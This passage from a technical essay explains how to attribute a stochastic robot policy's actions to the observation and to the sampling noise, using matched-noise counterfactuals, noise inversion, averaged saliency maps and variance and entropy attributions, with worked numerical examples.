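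He et al. also describe Streaming Flow Policy, which starts near recently executed actions, and VITA, which starts from an encoding of the camera image. Lee et al. list several more, including WarmPrior, which builds its starting distribution from the policy's previous predictions.

If such a starting point is treated as noise, the shares can sum to more than 100%. Suppose the proposal is 1 in one scene and −1 in another, both scenes are equally common, L is 0.5, and the flow leaves the start unchanged. The variance of the action is 1.25. The observation explains 1 of that 1.25, or 80%. The starting point explains all of it, because the action equals the starting point. The two shares sum to 180% because the starting point contains information about the scene, so both shares include the scene's effect.

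The shares sum to 100% again if we treat z as the noise instead of $x_0$. In the example, the observation accounts for 80% and z for 20%. A matched-noise comparison should also reuse z rather than $x_0$. A start of $x_0 = 1.2$ comes from z = 0.4 in one scene but would require z = 4.4 in the other, which practically never occurs.

Even when we use z, policies with identical behaviour can have different noise main effects. He et al. specify only the covariance of the starting noise, $LL^\top$, and many matrices L give the same covariance. Two programs could use different L and produce the same distribution of actions in every scene, but give different actions for the same z.

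### When the previous chunk is also an input

Real-time chunking, in which the policy generates a new chunk to fit the one the robot is still carrying out, adds another source of variation. The action becomes a(o, z, c), where c is the relevant part of the previous chunk. The new noise z is independent of both o and c. But c depends on the noise used in the previous call, and it is related to o because the robot has been following the previous chunk.

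If the previous chunk counts as part of the context, the effects of context and new noise can be separated as clearly as before. Dividing the context's share between the camera image and the previous chunk is harder because those two inputs are related. A comparison of two images must also hold the previous chunk, c, fixed, or it will include differences left over from earlier noise.

| Sampler or source | What is random | Is the split between observation and noise well defined? |
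|---|---|---|
| Flow matching or DDIM from Gaussian noise | z | Yes |
| DDPM, or DDIM with added noise | z and the later draws | Yes, if all draws count as noise |
| A2A without added noise | Nothing | Yes, but the noise share is zero |
| ProAct | The Gaussian draw z within the start | Yes for z, no for the starting point $x_0$ |
| Real-time chunking with a deterministic sampler | z, and earlier noise through the previous chunk | Yes for the new z, if the previous chunk counts as context |

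## Why did the robot act this way on this occasion?

When the action depends only on the observation and the starting noise, an investigator who has both can rerun a call exactly, then change one input at a time. A matched-noise comparison keeps the noise z and changes something in the observation, for instance by removing an object or moving it. The effect of the change on that call is

$$f(o, z) - f(o', z),$$

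where o′ is the altered observation. The investigator can also keep o and redraw z, to see what else the policy might have done in the same scene.

### A collision that needed two things

Suppose a robot reaches for a cup next to a bottle, and its gripper hits a rack if it goes more than 11.5 cm to the side. The policy moves the gripper to 10 + 2z cm with the bottle in view and to 9 + 1.5z cm without the bottle.

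| Noise | With the bottle | Without the bottle | Effect of the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = −1 | 8 cm | 7.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
| z = 0 | 10 cm | 9 cm | 1 cm |
| z = 1 | 12 cm | 10.5 cm | 1.5 cm |

In the call that failed, z was 1 and the gripper went to 12 cm. With the same noise and no bottle, it would have stopped at 10.5 cm, short of the rack. With the bottle and either of the other two noises, it would also have missed the rack. So the collision required both the bottle and an unlucky noise draw. This explains the action without assigning a share of it to each cause. The explanation can differ between calls. At z = 2, the gripper goes to 14 cm with the bottle and 12 cm without it, so it hits the rack either way.

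Using fresh noise in each run would mislead the investigator. If the run with the bottle draws −1 and the run without it draws 1, the results are 8 cm and 10.5 cm, and the bottle seems to have moved the gripper 2.5 cm away from the rack. With independent draws, the measured effect has a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, so it is negative in about 34% of pairs. With matched noise, the standard deviation is 0.5 cm and only 2% of pairs are negative. In those pairs, the bottle does move the gripper away from the rack. Averaging over many runs with fresh noise eventually gives the mean effect of 1 cm, but not the 1.5 cm effect in the failed call, and it takes 25 times as many pairs as matched noise to reach the same precision.

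With $\pi_{0.5}$, removing the bottle could also change the subtask text that the policy writes before it moves. Regenerating the text without the bottle, using the same random draws for the words, gives the bottle's full effect on the action, while holding the text fixed leaves out any effect that passes through it.

### Abduction, action, prediction

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) describes it as a hypothetical world in which everything stays fixed except the intervention. Counterfactuals are harder to work out when some of the things that must stay fixed were unobserved.

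The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. On half of all days, traffic is bad everywhere. On the other days, a route is clear unless it has an accident, which happens half the time on each route. The driver picks one route and gets stuck. On an average day, the other route would be clear with probability 1/4. But getting stuck is evidence that traffic is bad everywhere, and raises the probability of that from 1/2 to 2/3, so the chance that the other route would have been clear is only 1/6.

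This calculation has three steps. Abduction uses what happened to infer the unobserved conditions, action changes the choice in question, and prediction runs the model again under the inferred conditions. For a robot policy the unobserved condition is z, and the three steps give

$$a' = f\big(o',\, f^{-1}(o, a)\big),$$

where $f^{-1}(o, a)$ is the noise that leads from observation o to action a. The driver can only narrow down the conditions, so the answer remains a probability. If the noise-to-action map is invertible, the robot's action determines the noise completely and the answer is a single action. In the example, a gripper position of 12 cm with the bottle in view implies z = 1, which gives 10.5 cm without the bottle.

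Researchers use the same procedure to edit images. In *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022) ran DDIM backwards from a picture to its noise, then generated a new picture from that noise while a classifier steered it towards a different class. When the steering was too strong, the result could differ too much from the original. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) runs 20 steps backwards using a representation of the original image, then generates from the recovered noise using an edited representation. In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) generated chest X-rays as they might have looked if the patient's age or disease had been different.

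In these cases the network models the process that produced the picture. A patient's body produced the X-ray, and the recovered noise is part of a hypothesis about how. A robot's action, however, was computed from f and z, so the causal model is the program that produced it.

### Storing the noise or recovering it

The simplest way to know z is to store it. The noise for $\pi_0$ is 1,600 numbers per call, or about 6 kilobytes at 32 bits each. A seed takes less space, but it reproduces the noise only with the same random number generator and the same order of draws. With either record, the investigator can check it by rerunning the call and comparing the result with the logged action. For a DDPM policy, the log must also include every later draw.

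Without a log, the investigator has to recover the noise by running the sampler backwards from the action. Each forward step uses the velocity at its starting point, $x_k$, but the backward pass starts from the step's end point, $x_{k+1}$. Plain reversal uses the velocity at $x_{k+1}$ instead. This makes little difference with many small steps, but robot policies often take only ten. In the earlier one-number example with μ = 10 and σ = 2, ten steps turned a noise of 0.5 into an action of 10.86. Ten plain steps backwards from 10.86 give a noise of 0.37, and running the policy from 0.37 gives an action of 10.64.

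Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDAgger*, needed a more accurate method because they convert human corrections into noise, which they then use to train a controller. They guess $x_k$, compute the velocity at the guess, and use it to improve the guess:

$$x_k^{(m+1)} = x_{k+1} - \delta\, v_\theta\big(x_k^{(m)}, t_k, o\big)$$

The guesses converge if δL is below 1, where L is the fastest rate at which the velocity changes with x. Murray and colleagues tested this on $\pi_{0.5}$ with ten sampling steps. They recovered a noise for each of 29 action chunks, ran the policy forwards from it, and compared the result with the original chunk:

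| Method | Mean squared error | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reversal | 0.0329 | 315 ms |
| Gradient-based search for the noise, 20 steps | 0.0275 | 1,350 ms |
| Repeated correction of the whole path, 5 rounds | 0.0228 | 1,662 ms |
| Five guesses at each step | 0.00168 | 456 ms |

The typical error is about 0.18 for plain reversal and 0.04 for five guesses per step, on actions that run from −1 to 1. Ten guesses per step lowered the mean squared error only slightly, to 0.00147. The chunks came from a scripted expert, and the policy may be unable to produce some of them exactly. The policy's own actions should be easier to invert. In *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, Tang and colleagues found that plain reversal reconstructed $\pi_{0.5}$'s own actions better than it reconstructed demonstrations of tasks the model had not trained on.

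Plain reversal also tends to make an action look more typical than it was. In the one-number example, 10.64 is closer to the mean of 10 than the real action was. Tang and colleagues saw a similar shift in a toy model with four clusters of actions in seven dimensions, where using fewer steps moved unlikely actions further towards likely ones. They use this shift deliberately to turn a rough command such as "move left" into an action the policy might plausibly take. It is a drawback when investigating a rare failure, because the investigator needs to explain the unusual part of the action. Taking more steps backwards than the policy took forwards does not solve this, because the number of steps is part of f, so the investigator would be inverting a different function.

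Even an exact inversion can return the wrong noise if the logged action is slightly off. If σ is 0.1 cm, an error of 0.05 cm in the action changes the recovered noise by 0.5. Using that noise in an altered scene where σ is 2 cm puts the predicted action off by 1 cm. Chen and colleagues found that robot policies mostly shrink differences in noise, so running them backwards mostly enlarges errors. For image models, *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which small errors in the noise grow into large errors in the reconstructed picture. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) traces much of the error in recovered noise to the first backward steps, close to the finished image.

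Reproducing the original action is only a weak check on recovered noise, because many noises can give nearly the same action in the original scene but clearly different ones after the scene changes. The log may also be incomplete. The robots running $\pi_0$ carried out 25 of the 50 actions in each chunk, and many different noises would fit a record of those 25. Missing values matter less in the padding that $\pi_{0.5}$ adds to make every robot's actions the same length. Tang and colleagues replaced the noise in those positions with random numbers and saw no loss in performance.

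### The same behaviour, a different answer

The main objection to counterfactual explanations is that two policies can behave identically and still give different explanations. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) show this in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* with two programs that draw a random number U between 0 and 1. Both output U when a switch is on. When it is off, one outputs U − 1 and the other outputs −U. With the switch off, each program is equally likely to output any number between −1 and 0, so observing the outputs can't reveal which program is running. Suppose the switch was off and the output was −0.3. Then U was 0.7 in the first program and 0.3 in the second, and those are the numbers they would have output with the switch on.

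Flipping the sign of the noise term, as in the earlier variance example, also changes the bottle's effect on the gripper. If the policy computed 9 − 1.5z without the bottle, the failed call, which had z = 1, would have ended at 7.5 cm in that scene. The bottle's effect on that call would then be 4.5 cm instead of 1.5 cm.

A deployed policy is one program with one noise-to-action map, so anyone with its weights, the observation and the noise can repeat the comparison and get the same answer. The answer holds for this program, including its sampler and number of steps, but another policy with the same behaviour might have missed the rack by a different distance or not missed it at all.

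Some counterfactual statements hold for every policy with the same behaviour. In the example, the gripper hits the rack in 22.7% of calls with the bottle and 4.8% without it. At most 4.8% of noises can therefore cause a collision in both scenes, which is about 21% of the noises that cause one with the bottle. So removing the bottle would have prevented at least 79% of the collisions under any noise-to-action map that produces this behaviour. It would have prevented about 79% under the original policy and all of them under the sign-flipped policy.

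*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) computes bounds of this kind for systems that move between a limited number of states. The bounds cover every causal model that fits the known probabilities and can be too wide to be useful. In one small example, a transition with an ordinary probability of 0.4 could have any counterfactual probability from 0 to 1. A popular causal model gave 0.35, but the data don't support that model over the others. The paper narrows the bounds by adding assumptions, for example that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual world. In the example, these assumptions leave 0.4 as the only possible value.

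### When every model must agree

Restricting the noise-to-action map can also remove the ambiguity. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that there is only one answer if the outcome is a single number that rises with a single noise value in every situation. Flipping the sign of the noise in one situation violates this condition. They also prove that there is no such guarantee for noise with several dimensions without further assumptions.

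De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues explain that an invertible map does not guarantee a unique answer in higher dimensions, because the noise can still be rotated differently in each situation. They prove that the answer is unique, under some technical conditions, if the map for each situation is an optimal transport map. Such a map turns the noise distribution into the outcome distribution while moving points by the smallest average squared distance. It generalizes the one-dimensional rule that a larger noise value gives a larger outcome.

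De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on a problem with a known answer. Given one point on an ellipse, the model had to predict where it would have been at other angles. With ten network evaluations, the average error was 9.2% for an ordinary flow model and 0.8% for one trained towards optimal transport. With 50 evaluations, the ordinary model's error fell to 2.3%, so most of its error with ten evaluations came from the large steps. Standard training for robot policies pairs noise and actions at random and does not aim for optimal transport, which the researchers say is still hard to scale to large problems.

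A more practical test for robots would be to retrain the policy and check whether the explanation stays the same. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on image generators in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*. They gave separately trained diffusion models the same 10,000 starting noises and used a copy-detection network to count how often the resulting images matched. With a deterministic sampler, models trained on the same data often produced nearly identical images, even when their architectures and training methods differed. This happened both when the training set was small enough to memorise and when it was large enough for the models to produce new images. It did not happen with GANs and VAEs, two other kinds of image generator.

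Zhang and colleagues did not test robot policies, which may agree with each other less. Robot data are so sparse that the network must infer most of the action distribution from other scenes, and two networks could do this differently. But Lee and colleagues found that the temporal mean of the noise shifted actions in much the same direction in $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7. An explanation of which way a whole chunk shifted may therefore apply to other policies more easily than one of the exact timing of a grasp.

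### One draw in a long rollout

A failed attempt usually involves many calls, each with its own noise, and changing the noise in one call also changes the later observations. To isolate the effect of a single draw, Wang ran simulated rollouts in pairs. The two rollouts were identical up to a chosen boundary between chunks, used different noise at that boundary, and shared the same noise at each later call. Wang repeated this with many sets of later noise in each context.

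He chose the new noise to make the transition between chunks either smoother or rougher than the original noise did. The two strongest results come from the same task:

| Transition with the new noise | Successes with the original noise | Successes with the new noise |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother | 127 of 180 | 147 of 180 |
| Rougher | 2 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

In the context with 60 pairs, the robot failed with the original noise draw at that boundary almost regardless of the noise that followed. The p-value of 4.55 × 10⁻¹³ equals 2⁻⁴¹, which is what a one-sided sign test gives if 41 pairs improved and none got worse, so the new noise probably never turned a success into a failure. The result is less clear in the context with 180 pairs, where the net gain was 20 successes but as many as 53 pairs could have improved while 33 got worse.

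Wang found these contexts by searching for cases in which the robot had succeeded with a rougher transition but failed with both the original noise and a smoother one. From the 223 candidates, he kept those where the roughness responded steadily to changes in the noise. He then chose the size of the change using one set of later noises and tested it on another, so that the choice would not inflate the result. The two contexts in the table were the strongest in a final list of 12. Several others that had passed the earlier checks showed little or no effect.

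This search weakens the result for the smoother transition, because its p-value rises from 0.0093 to about 0.11 after a simple correction for 12 candidates. The result for the rougher transition remains clearly significant after any such correction. But the search targeted moments where the original noise had led to failure, so 2 successes in 60 is not the success rate for a typical draw. The experiment shows that a single draw can determine a rollout's outcome, but not how often this happens.

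Wang attributes the change in outcome to the roughness of the transition. But new noise changes the whole chunk, so the robot may instead have succeeded because it moved to a better place. Rougher transitions also had a lower average success rate on this task. When Wang steered the noise at every boundary, the success rate was 79.1% with smoother transitions, 67.4% without steering and 53.5% with rougher ones, though with 43 episodes each the confidence intervals overlap. Based on those averages, one would have recommended a smoother transition in this context, even though a rougher one rescued most of the failed attempts.

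### Randomness outside the policy

Wang could restore the simulator to exactly the same state before each run, which is impossible with a physical robot. A matched-noise comparison of the physical robot's action is still possible, because it only requires rerunning the policy on stored data. But whether a different action would have succeeded also depends on friction, the object's weight and small disturbances.

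*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a model that also recovers this physical randomness. The model infers lasting properties, such as mass and friction, and the disturbances that occurred from an observed motion. It then holds both fixed, replaces the action and predicts the result. For example, if a push failed to separate two blocks, the model could estimate whether a stronger push would have worked on the same blocks under the same disturbances. This could distinguish failures that a better action would have avoided from those that no action could have prevented. To plan another attempt, the model would keep the inferred mass and friction but sample new disturbances, because the old ones won't recur.

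Evaluating two actions under the same inferred conditions has the same advantage as matching the policy's noise. If the outcomes of the two actions vary equally and have correlation ρ, the number of simulated runs needed for a given precision is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, a tenth as many runs are enough.

A deployed policy has one known map from inputs to actions, but nobody can look up how friction and disturbances in the physical world turn an action into an outcome. Yang, Sun and Zhao prove that recorded outcomes can determine the average advantage of one action over another, but not how often switching would have turned a success into a failure. To estimate that frequency, their model relies on assumptions, including that an action affects only the objects it reaches directly or through other objects. They plan to test the model's predictions by copying a simulator's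 state and running different actions with the same random seed, but the paper reports no results.

Without such a model, an investigator can put the objects back and repeat the attempt several times each with the original noise and a replacement. This gives a success rate for each noise in a similar situation, but the investigator can't tell from these rates what would have happened on the original attempt with the replacement noise.

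## What does an attribution averaged over many seeds show?

An attribution averaged over many seeds shows how the mean action depends on the observation. To make one, an analyst holds the observation fixed, runs the policy with many noise samples, computes a saliency map for each run and averages the maps. The average does not depend on a single random draw, but it leaves out how the observation changes the spread of the actions. If the policy can switch between plans, an average over a few dozen seeds can have the wrong sign.

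### The gradient of the mean action

The simplest map is the gradient of one action number with respect to each pixel. If f has no jumps and its gradients are not too extreme, averaging over the noise and taking the gradient give the same result in either order:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\frac{\partial f(o,z)}{\partial o}\right] = \frac{\partial}{\partial o}\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(o,z)\big]$$

The average of the single-seed maps equals the map of the mean action, so the averaged map explains only the mean of the action distribution. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) proves the same equality for gradients that engineers use to tune a controller in a physics simulator.

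In the one-number example, a = μ(o) + σ(o)z, the gradient for one seed is μ′(o) + σ′(o)z. Over many seeds, the second term averages to zero, leaving μ′(o). Suppose glare on the table makes the gripper's position twice as variable without changing its average. The glare will show up in single-seed maps, positive for some seeds and negative for others, but the averaged map will be blank there.

Shapley values computed for a mean also miss inputs that affect only the variance. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the output Y has mean X and variance Z², much like Zhu and Sudret's toy simulator. The standard method assigns all the credit to X and none to Z.

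The average of the maps also equals the map of the mean action for any method in which the scores for a sum of outputs equal the sum of the scores for each output. One such method multiplies the gradient by the change from a reference image. The equality fails if the software takes absolute values or rescales each map to the same brightness before averaging.

### A path that switches sides

Suppose a robot passes an obstacle 20 cm to the left or 20 cm to the right with equal probability. If positions to the right count as positive and the obstacle stands at 0, the mean action is 0. Now someone moves the obstacle 1 cm to the right. Every path shifts with it by 1 cm, but there is less room on the right, so 10% of all seeds switch from right to left. The robot now passes at −19 cm for 60% of the seeds and at +21 cm for 40%, and the mean is

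$$0.6 \times (-19) + 0.4 \times 21 = -3 \text{ cm}.$$

The shift of the paths contributes +1 cm. The switching contributes −4 cm, because a tenth of the seeds move 40 cm to the left.

A smooth network turns the switch into a steep slope between the two paths. Suppose that 1% of seeds lie on this slope at any one position of the obstacle. Since 10% of seeds cross over per centimetre, each seed crosses all 40 cm while the obstacle moves only 0.1 cm. The gradient for a seed on the slope is therefore −400 + 1 = −399, compared with +1 for the other 99%. The average is still correct:

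$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-399) = -3$$

But a small sample will probably contain no seed on the slope:

| Seeds | Chance that none is on the slope | Average gradient if exactly one is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | −39 |
| 20 | 82% | −19 |
| 100 | 37% | −3 |
| 400 | 2% | 0 |

If no seed is on the slope, the average gradient is +1, which has the wrong sign. Every seed also gives the same gradient, so the estimated error is zero. The true standard deviation of the gradients is about 40, so it takes about 1,600 seeds to bring the standard error of the average down to 1.

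Suh and colleagues call this problem empirical bias. Their simplest example is a random number that equals 1/β with probability β and is otherwise zero. Its mean is 1, but if β is 0.001, 100 draws are all zero about 90% of the time. They show that friction and contact in simulators produce gradients of this kind.

If the function has a true jump, averaging gradients over more seeds doesn't help. In the obstacle example, every gradient would be +1, and so would their average. Most of a policy's network is continuous, but the wording of the subtask text in $\pi_{0.5}$ changes abruptly, so gradients miss any effect the image has on the action through that text.

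It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues reproduced the bias in small test problems but found that it seemed to play a minimal role in standard robot control tasks (*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, 2026). They studied controller training, not attribution. The obstacle example also requires a policy with two plans in the same scene, which many trained policies lack. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that standard diffusion policies often collapse to one plan even when the demonstrations contain two.

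### Other ways to summarise the distribution

Zhu and Sudret consider it too vague to ask which input has the strongest effect on a random output. In their toy simulator, Y = X₁ + X₂Z, X₁ accounts for all the variation in the mean and X₂ for all the variation in the variance. With the noise fixed at z, the share of X₁ is 1/(1 + z²), which is 50% at z = 1 and 20% at z = 2. An analyst therefore has to choose which property of the distribution to explain. These are the main options, with their values in the obstacle example for each centimetre that the obstacle moves to the right:

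| Attribution | Formula | What it measures | Obstacle example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean action | $\mathbb{E}_z[\partial f/\partial o]$ | Shift of the average action | −3 cm |
| Mean absolute gradient | $\mathbb{E}_z\lvert\partial f/\partial o\rvert$ | Size of the response at fixed noise, in either direction | 5 cm |
| Within a mode | $\partial m_k/\partial o$ | Shift of the mean action $m_k$ in mode k | +1 cm for each side |
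| Probability of a mode | $\partial p_k/\partial o$ | Change in how often the policy chooses mode k | −10 points for the right side |
| Spread | $\partial\,\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o)/\partial o$ | Change in the variance across seeds | 0 |
| Log-likelihood | $\partial \log p(a \mid o)/\partial o$ | Relative change in how likely one given action is | −0.2 for choosing the right side |

The mean absolute gradient detects features that affect only the spread. In the glare example, where μ′ = 0, it is about 0.8 times |σ′|. It does not show the direction of the effect, and it depends on the noise-to-action map. If a change in the image only rotates the noise, individual seeds give different actions, so the score is positive even though the distribution of actions stays the same. In the obstacle example, it is as hard to estimate as the mean gradient, because most of the 5 cm comes from the few seeds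 on the slope.

### Separating shifts from switches

When the actions form clusters, the gradient of the mean action has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[a \mid o]}{\partial o} = \sum_k p_k\,\frac{\partial m_k}{\partial o} + \sum_k m_k\,\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial o}$$

The first sum is the effect of shifting each path, and the second is the effect of switching between paths. In the obstacle example, they are +1 and −4. Readers can tell from these two values, though not from their total of −3, that the robot will keep its distance from the obstacle but go left more often.

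The probability of a mode is hard to differentiate because each run ends in one mode or another. A tiny change in the image leaves almost every run in the same mode, so the gradient of each run's mode label is zero. An analyst can instead make a larger change, such as moving the obstacle a centimetre or covering part of the image, then rerun the policy with the same noises and count how many runs switch modes.

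In *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024), Franceschi, Donini and colleagues developed a general form of this comparison for classifiers and language models. They add a feature to the input, keep the noise fixed and record how the output changes. Repeating this over many noise samples and many sets of other features gives a distribution of changes, whose mean is the usual Shapley-style score. The distribution also gives the probability that the feature changes the outcome at all.

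This probability is meaningful only if both runs in a pair use the same noise. In the obstacle example, 10% of seeds switch sides when the noise is the same before and after the move. With independent noise, the two runs end on different sides half the time. Franceschi and colleagues point out that even a feature with no effect would seem to change the outcome in up to half of such pairs.

They also state that their results do not depend on how the program turns noise into outputs. This is true of the mean, but the whole distribution of changes depends on the noise-to-action map, as does the noise main effect. In the obstacle example, the probability of going right falls by 10 percentage points under every map that produces this behaviour, but the share of seeds that switch can range from 10% to 90%.

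Gradients can still be used for a mode's probability if the policy's log-likelihood is available:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial o} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{a \in k\}\,\frac{\partial \log p(a \mid o)}{\partial o}\right]$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}\{a \in k\}$ is 1 if the action belongs to mode k and 0 otherwise, so we don't have to differentiate through the label. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to find which internal parts of a language model contribute to correct answers. It multiplies the gradient of each word's log-probability by a measure of how good the outcome was. For a robot, the outcome could be passing on the right or completing the task.

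Language models output the probability of each word, but diffusion and flow policies do not output the probability of an action. If the sampler is deterministic and invertible, it follows from the noise:

$$\log p(a \mid o) = \log \varphi(z) - \log\left\lvert\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right\rvert, \qquad z = f^{-1}(o,a)$$

Here φ is the density of the noise. For a chunk of 900 numbers, this requires the noise that produced the action and the determinant of a 900 × 900 matrix of gradients.

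The log-likelihood can also explain why the policy was likely to produce one particular action. In the one-number example, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(a \mid o)}{\partial o} = \frac{z\,\mu' + (z^2-1)\,\sigma'}{\sigma}, \qquad z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

In a Gaussian policy, a feature that widens the spread makes actions near the mean less likely and actions more than one standard deviation away more likely. The log-likelihood gradient always averages to zero over the policy's own actions, because z, an action's signed distance from the mean in standard deviations, has mean 0 and z² has mean 1. The same is true of any smooth distribution, since its total probability stays at 1. An averaged log-likelihood map is therefore blank except for sampling error.

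### Explaining the spread

Single-seed gradients already contain the information needed to explain the variance across seeds. Differentiating the variance gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o)}{\partial o} = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_z\!\left(f(o,z),\ \frac{\partial f(o,z)}{\partial o}\right).$$

A pixel increases the spread if brightening it pushes high actions higher and low actions lower. For a = μ + σz, the formula correctly gives 2σσ′, the derivative of the variance σ². The formula uses only the action and the map for each seed, so it requires no extra runs.

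Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, divide the variance itself among the features. They developed the method to explain disagreement among separately trained models, but the same algebra works with seeds in place of models. The method first divides each seed's action among the features. The covariance matrix of these scores across seeds then shows how much each feature, and each pair of features, contributes to the variance.

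For example, suppose a cup contributes 3 + 2z to the gripper's position and a bottle contributes 1 − z. The position is 4 + z, with a variance of 1:

| | Average contribution | Own variance | Own variance plus half of the joint terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bottle | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The covariance between the two contributions is −2 and appears twice in the matrix, so the four entries sum to 4 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 1. Bley and colleagues offer both summaries on the right. A feature's own variance is never negative, so it cannot show that the bottle partly cancels the randomness entering through the cup. Scores that include the joint terms do show this, and they add up to the variance being explained.

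When applied to a robot policy, this method can miss variation in the action. Many attribution methods explain the difference from a reference image o₀, so their scores for one seed sum to f(o, z) − f(o₀, z), and their covariances explain the variance of that difference. If the noise shifts the action by the same amount for both images, the difference does not vary and every covariance score is zero, even though the action varies across seeds. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, add that the covariance method is not valid with explanation methods that themselves rely on random sampling, such as LIME.

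Variance is a poor measure of uncertainty when there are several modes. Suppose the robot's paths on each side of the obstacle have a standard deviation of 1 cm. If this rises to 3 cm, the robot has become much less precise, but the total variance rises only from 401 to 409 cm² because most of it comes from the distance between the two sides. Entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread out, rises by 1.6 bits, the same as it would with a single path.

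For this reason, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy to detect when a robot is about to fail. The method samples a batch of action chunks for the current observation, sorts the values of each number in the action into bins, and computes the entropy from the counts. It does this separately for each step of the chunk and adds up the results, because covering all combinations of steps would take far too many samples. It raises an alarm only if the entropy stays high and the observations are unfamiliar.

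Römer and colleagues do not attribute the entropy to parts of the image. For other kinds of models, Watson and colleagues use Shapley values to divide a prediction's entropy among its input features. In the example with X and Z, this credits Z with setting the spread. Combining the two approaches would show which objects make a robot's actions uncertain. Entropy computed from counts in bins has no useful gradient, so an analyst would have to cover parts of the image and recompute the entropy each time.

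### How many seeds are enough

If the single-seed gradients have standard deviation s, their average over N independent seeds has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the error takes four times as many seeds. In a smooth example with μ′ = 1 and σ′ = 0.5, s is 0.5, and 25 seeds reduce the error to 0.1. The obstacle example needs about 1,600 seeds for an error of 1, so the number of seeds needed depends on the scene.

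Sampling error can also make irrelevant pixels look important. Saliency maps often show the absolute value of the average gradient. For a pixel with no effect on the mean action, this value averages about $0.8\,s/\sqrt{N}$ instead of zero, which is 0.08 for $s = 0.5$ and 25 seeds. A background this bright is not evidence that the policy uses those pixels.

Matched noise again reduces the error for methods that compare two images. Zhu and Sudret call this technique common random numbers. If the obstacle moves by 1 cm and the noise stays the same, the action changes by +1 cm for 90% of seeds and by −39 cm for the other 10%. The standard deviation of the change is 12 cm, so 144 pairs of runs give a standard error of 1 cm. With independent noise, it takes 784 pairs to reach the same standard error.

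The comparison also needs far fewer seeds than the gradient to estimate the same −3, because a full centimetre of movement makes 10% of seeds switch, whereas only 1% are on the slope at any one position. A larger change to the image therefore detects switching better, but it gives only the average effect over that distance and can miss finer detail.

### Pairing each noise with its opposite

Antithetic sampling runs the policy with z and −z and averages the two results. If ρ is the correlation between them, the standard error is $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ times the error from the same number of independent runs. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this formula in *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* and show that image generators tend to produce strongly negative correlations. After they subtracted the average image, the mean correlation between images generated from z and −z was −0.86 for a model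 that generates small photographs, −0.78 for one that generates faces, and −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The correlation between images generated from independent noises was about zero.

The benefit of antithetic pairs and related methods depended on the quantity being estimated. Independent sampling needed between 3 and 136 times as many images to estimate simple properties, such as brightness, with the same precision. It needed only 1.3 to 1.8 times as many to estimate the error of models that reconstruct damaged images. Gains were small for scores that depend on the image in a strongly nonlinear way, such as how well it matches a text.

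*DiffImaginE* (2026) gives an exact condition for when pairing helps. Any function of the noise is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when z becomes −z, and an even part, which stays the same. Averaging the pair removes the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. Pairing therefore helps if the odd part has more variance than the even part, and makes the estimate worse if it has less.

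The varying part of the gradient μ′ + σ′z is odd in z, so averaging a single pair of runs, with noise z and −z, gives μ′ exactly. Squared deviations from the mean are even in z, so both runs in a pair give the same value. Estimating the spread from 50 pairs is therefore no better than estimating it from 50 independent runs, and it takes twice the computation.

The obstacle example shows that pairing can make the average action more accurate but the average gradient less accurate. When the two sides are equally likely, z and −z always send the robot to opposite sides, so a single pair gives the mean action exactly. But the slope is centered on z = 0, so whenever z is on it, −z is too. The gradient is the same at z and −z, so pairing doubles the variance of its average. With 20 runs, the chance that none lands on the slope rises from 82% to 90%.

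Lee and colleagues found that replacing z with −z almost exactly reversed the deviation of a robot's action from the mean, so pairing the two should be very effective for estimating a policy's mean action. But nobody seems to have measured the correlation between the two gradients in a pair. *Cyclostationary Phase Conditioning for Medical Time Series Diffusion* (2026), which uses antithetic pairs to reconstruct medical signals, notes that nothing guarantees a negative correlation after the noise has passed through a learned network. A trial with a few dozen pairs can show whether the correlation is negative for the quantity of interest. The standard error must be calculated from the pair averages, since the two runs in a pair are not independent.

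### What to report with an averaged map

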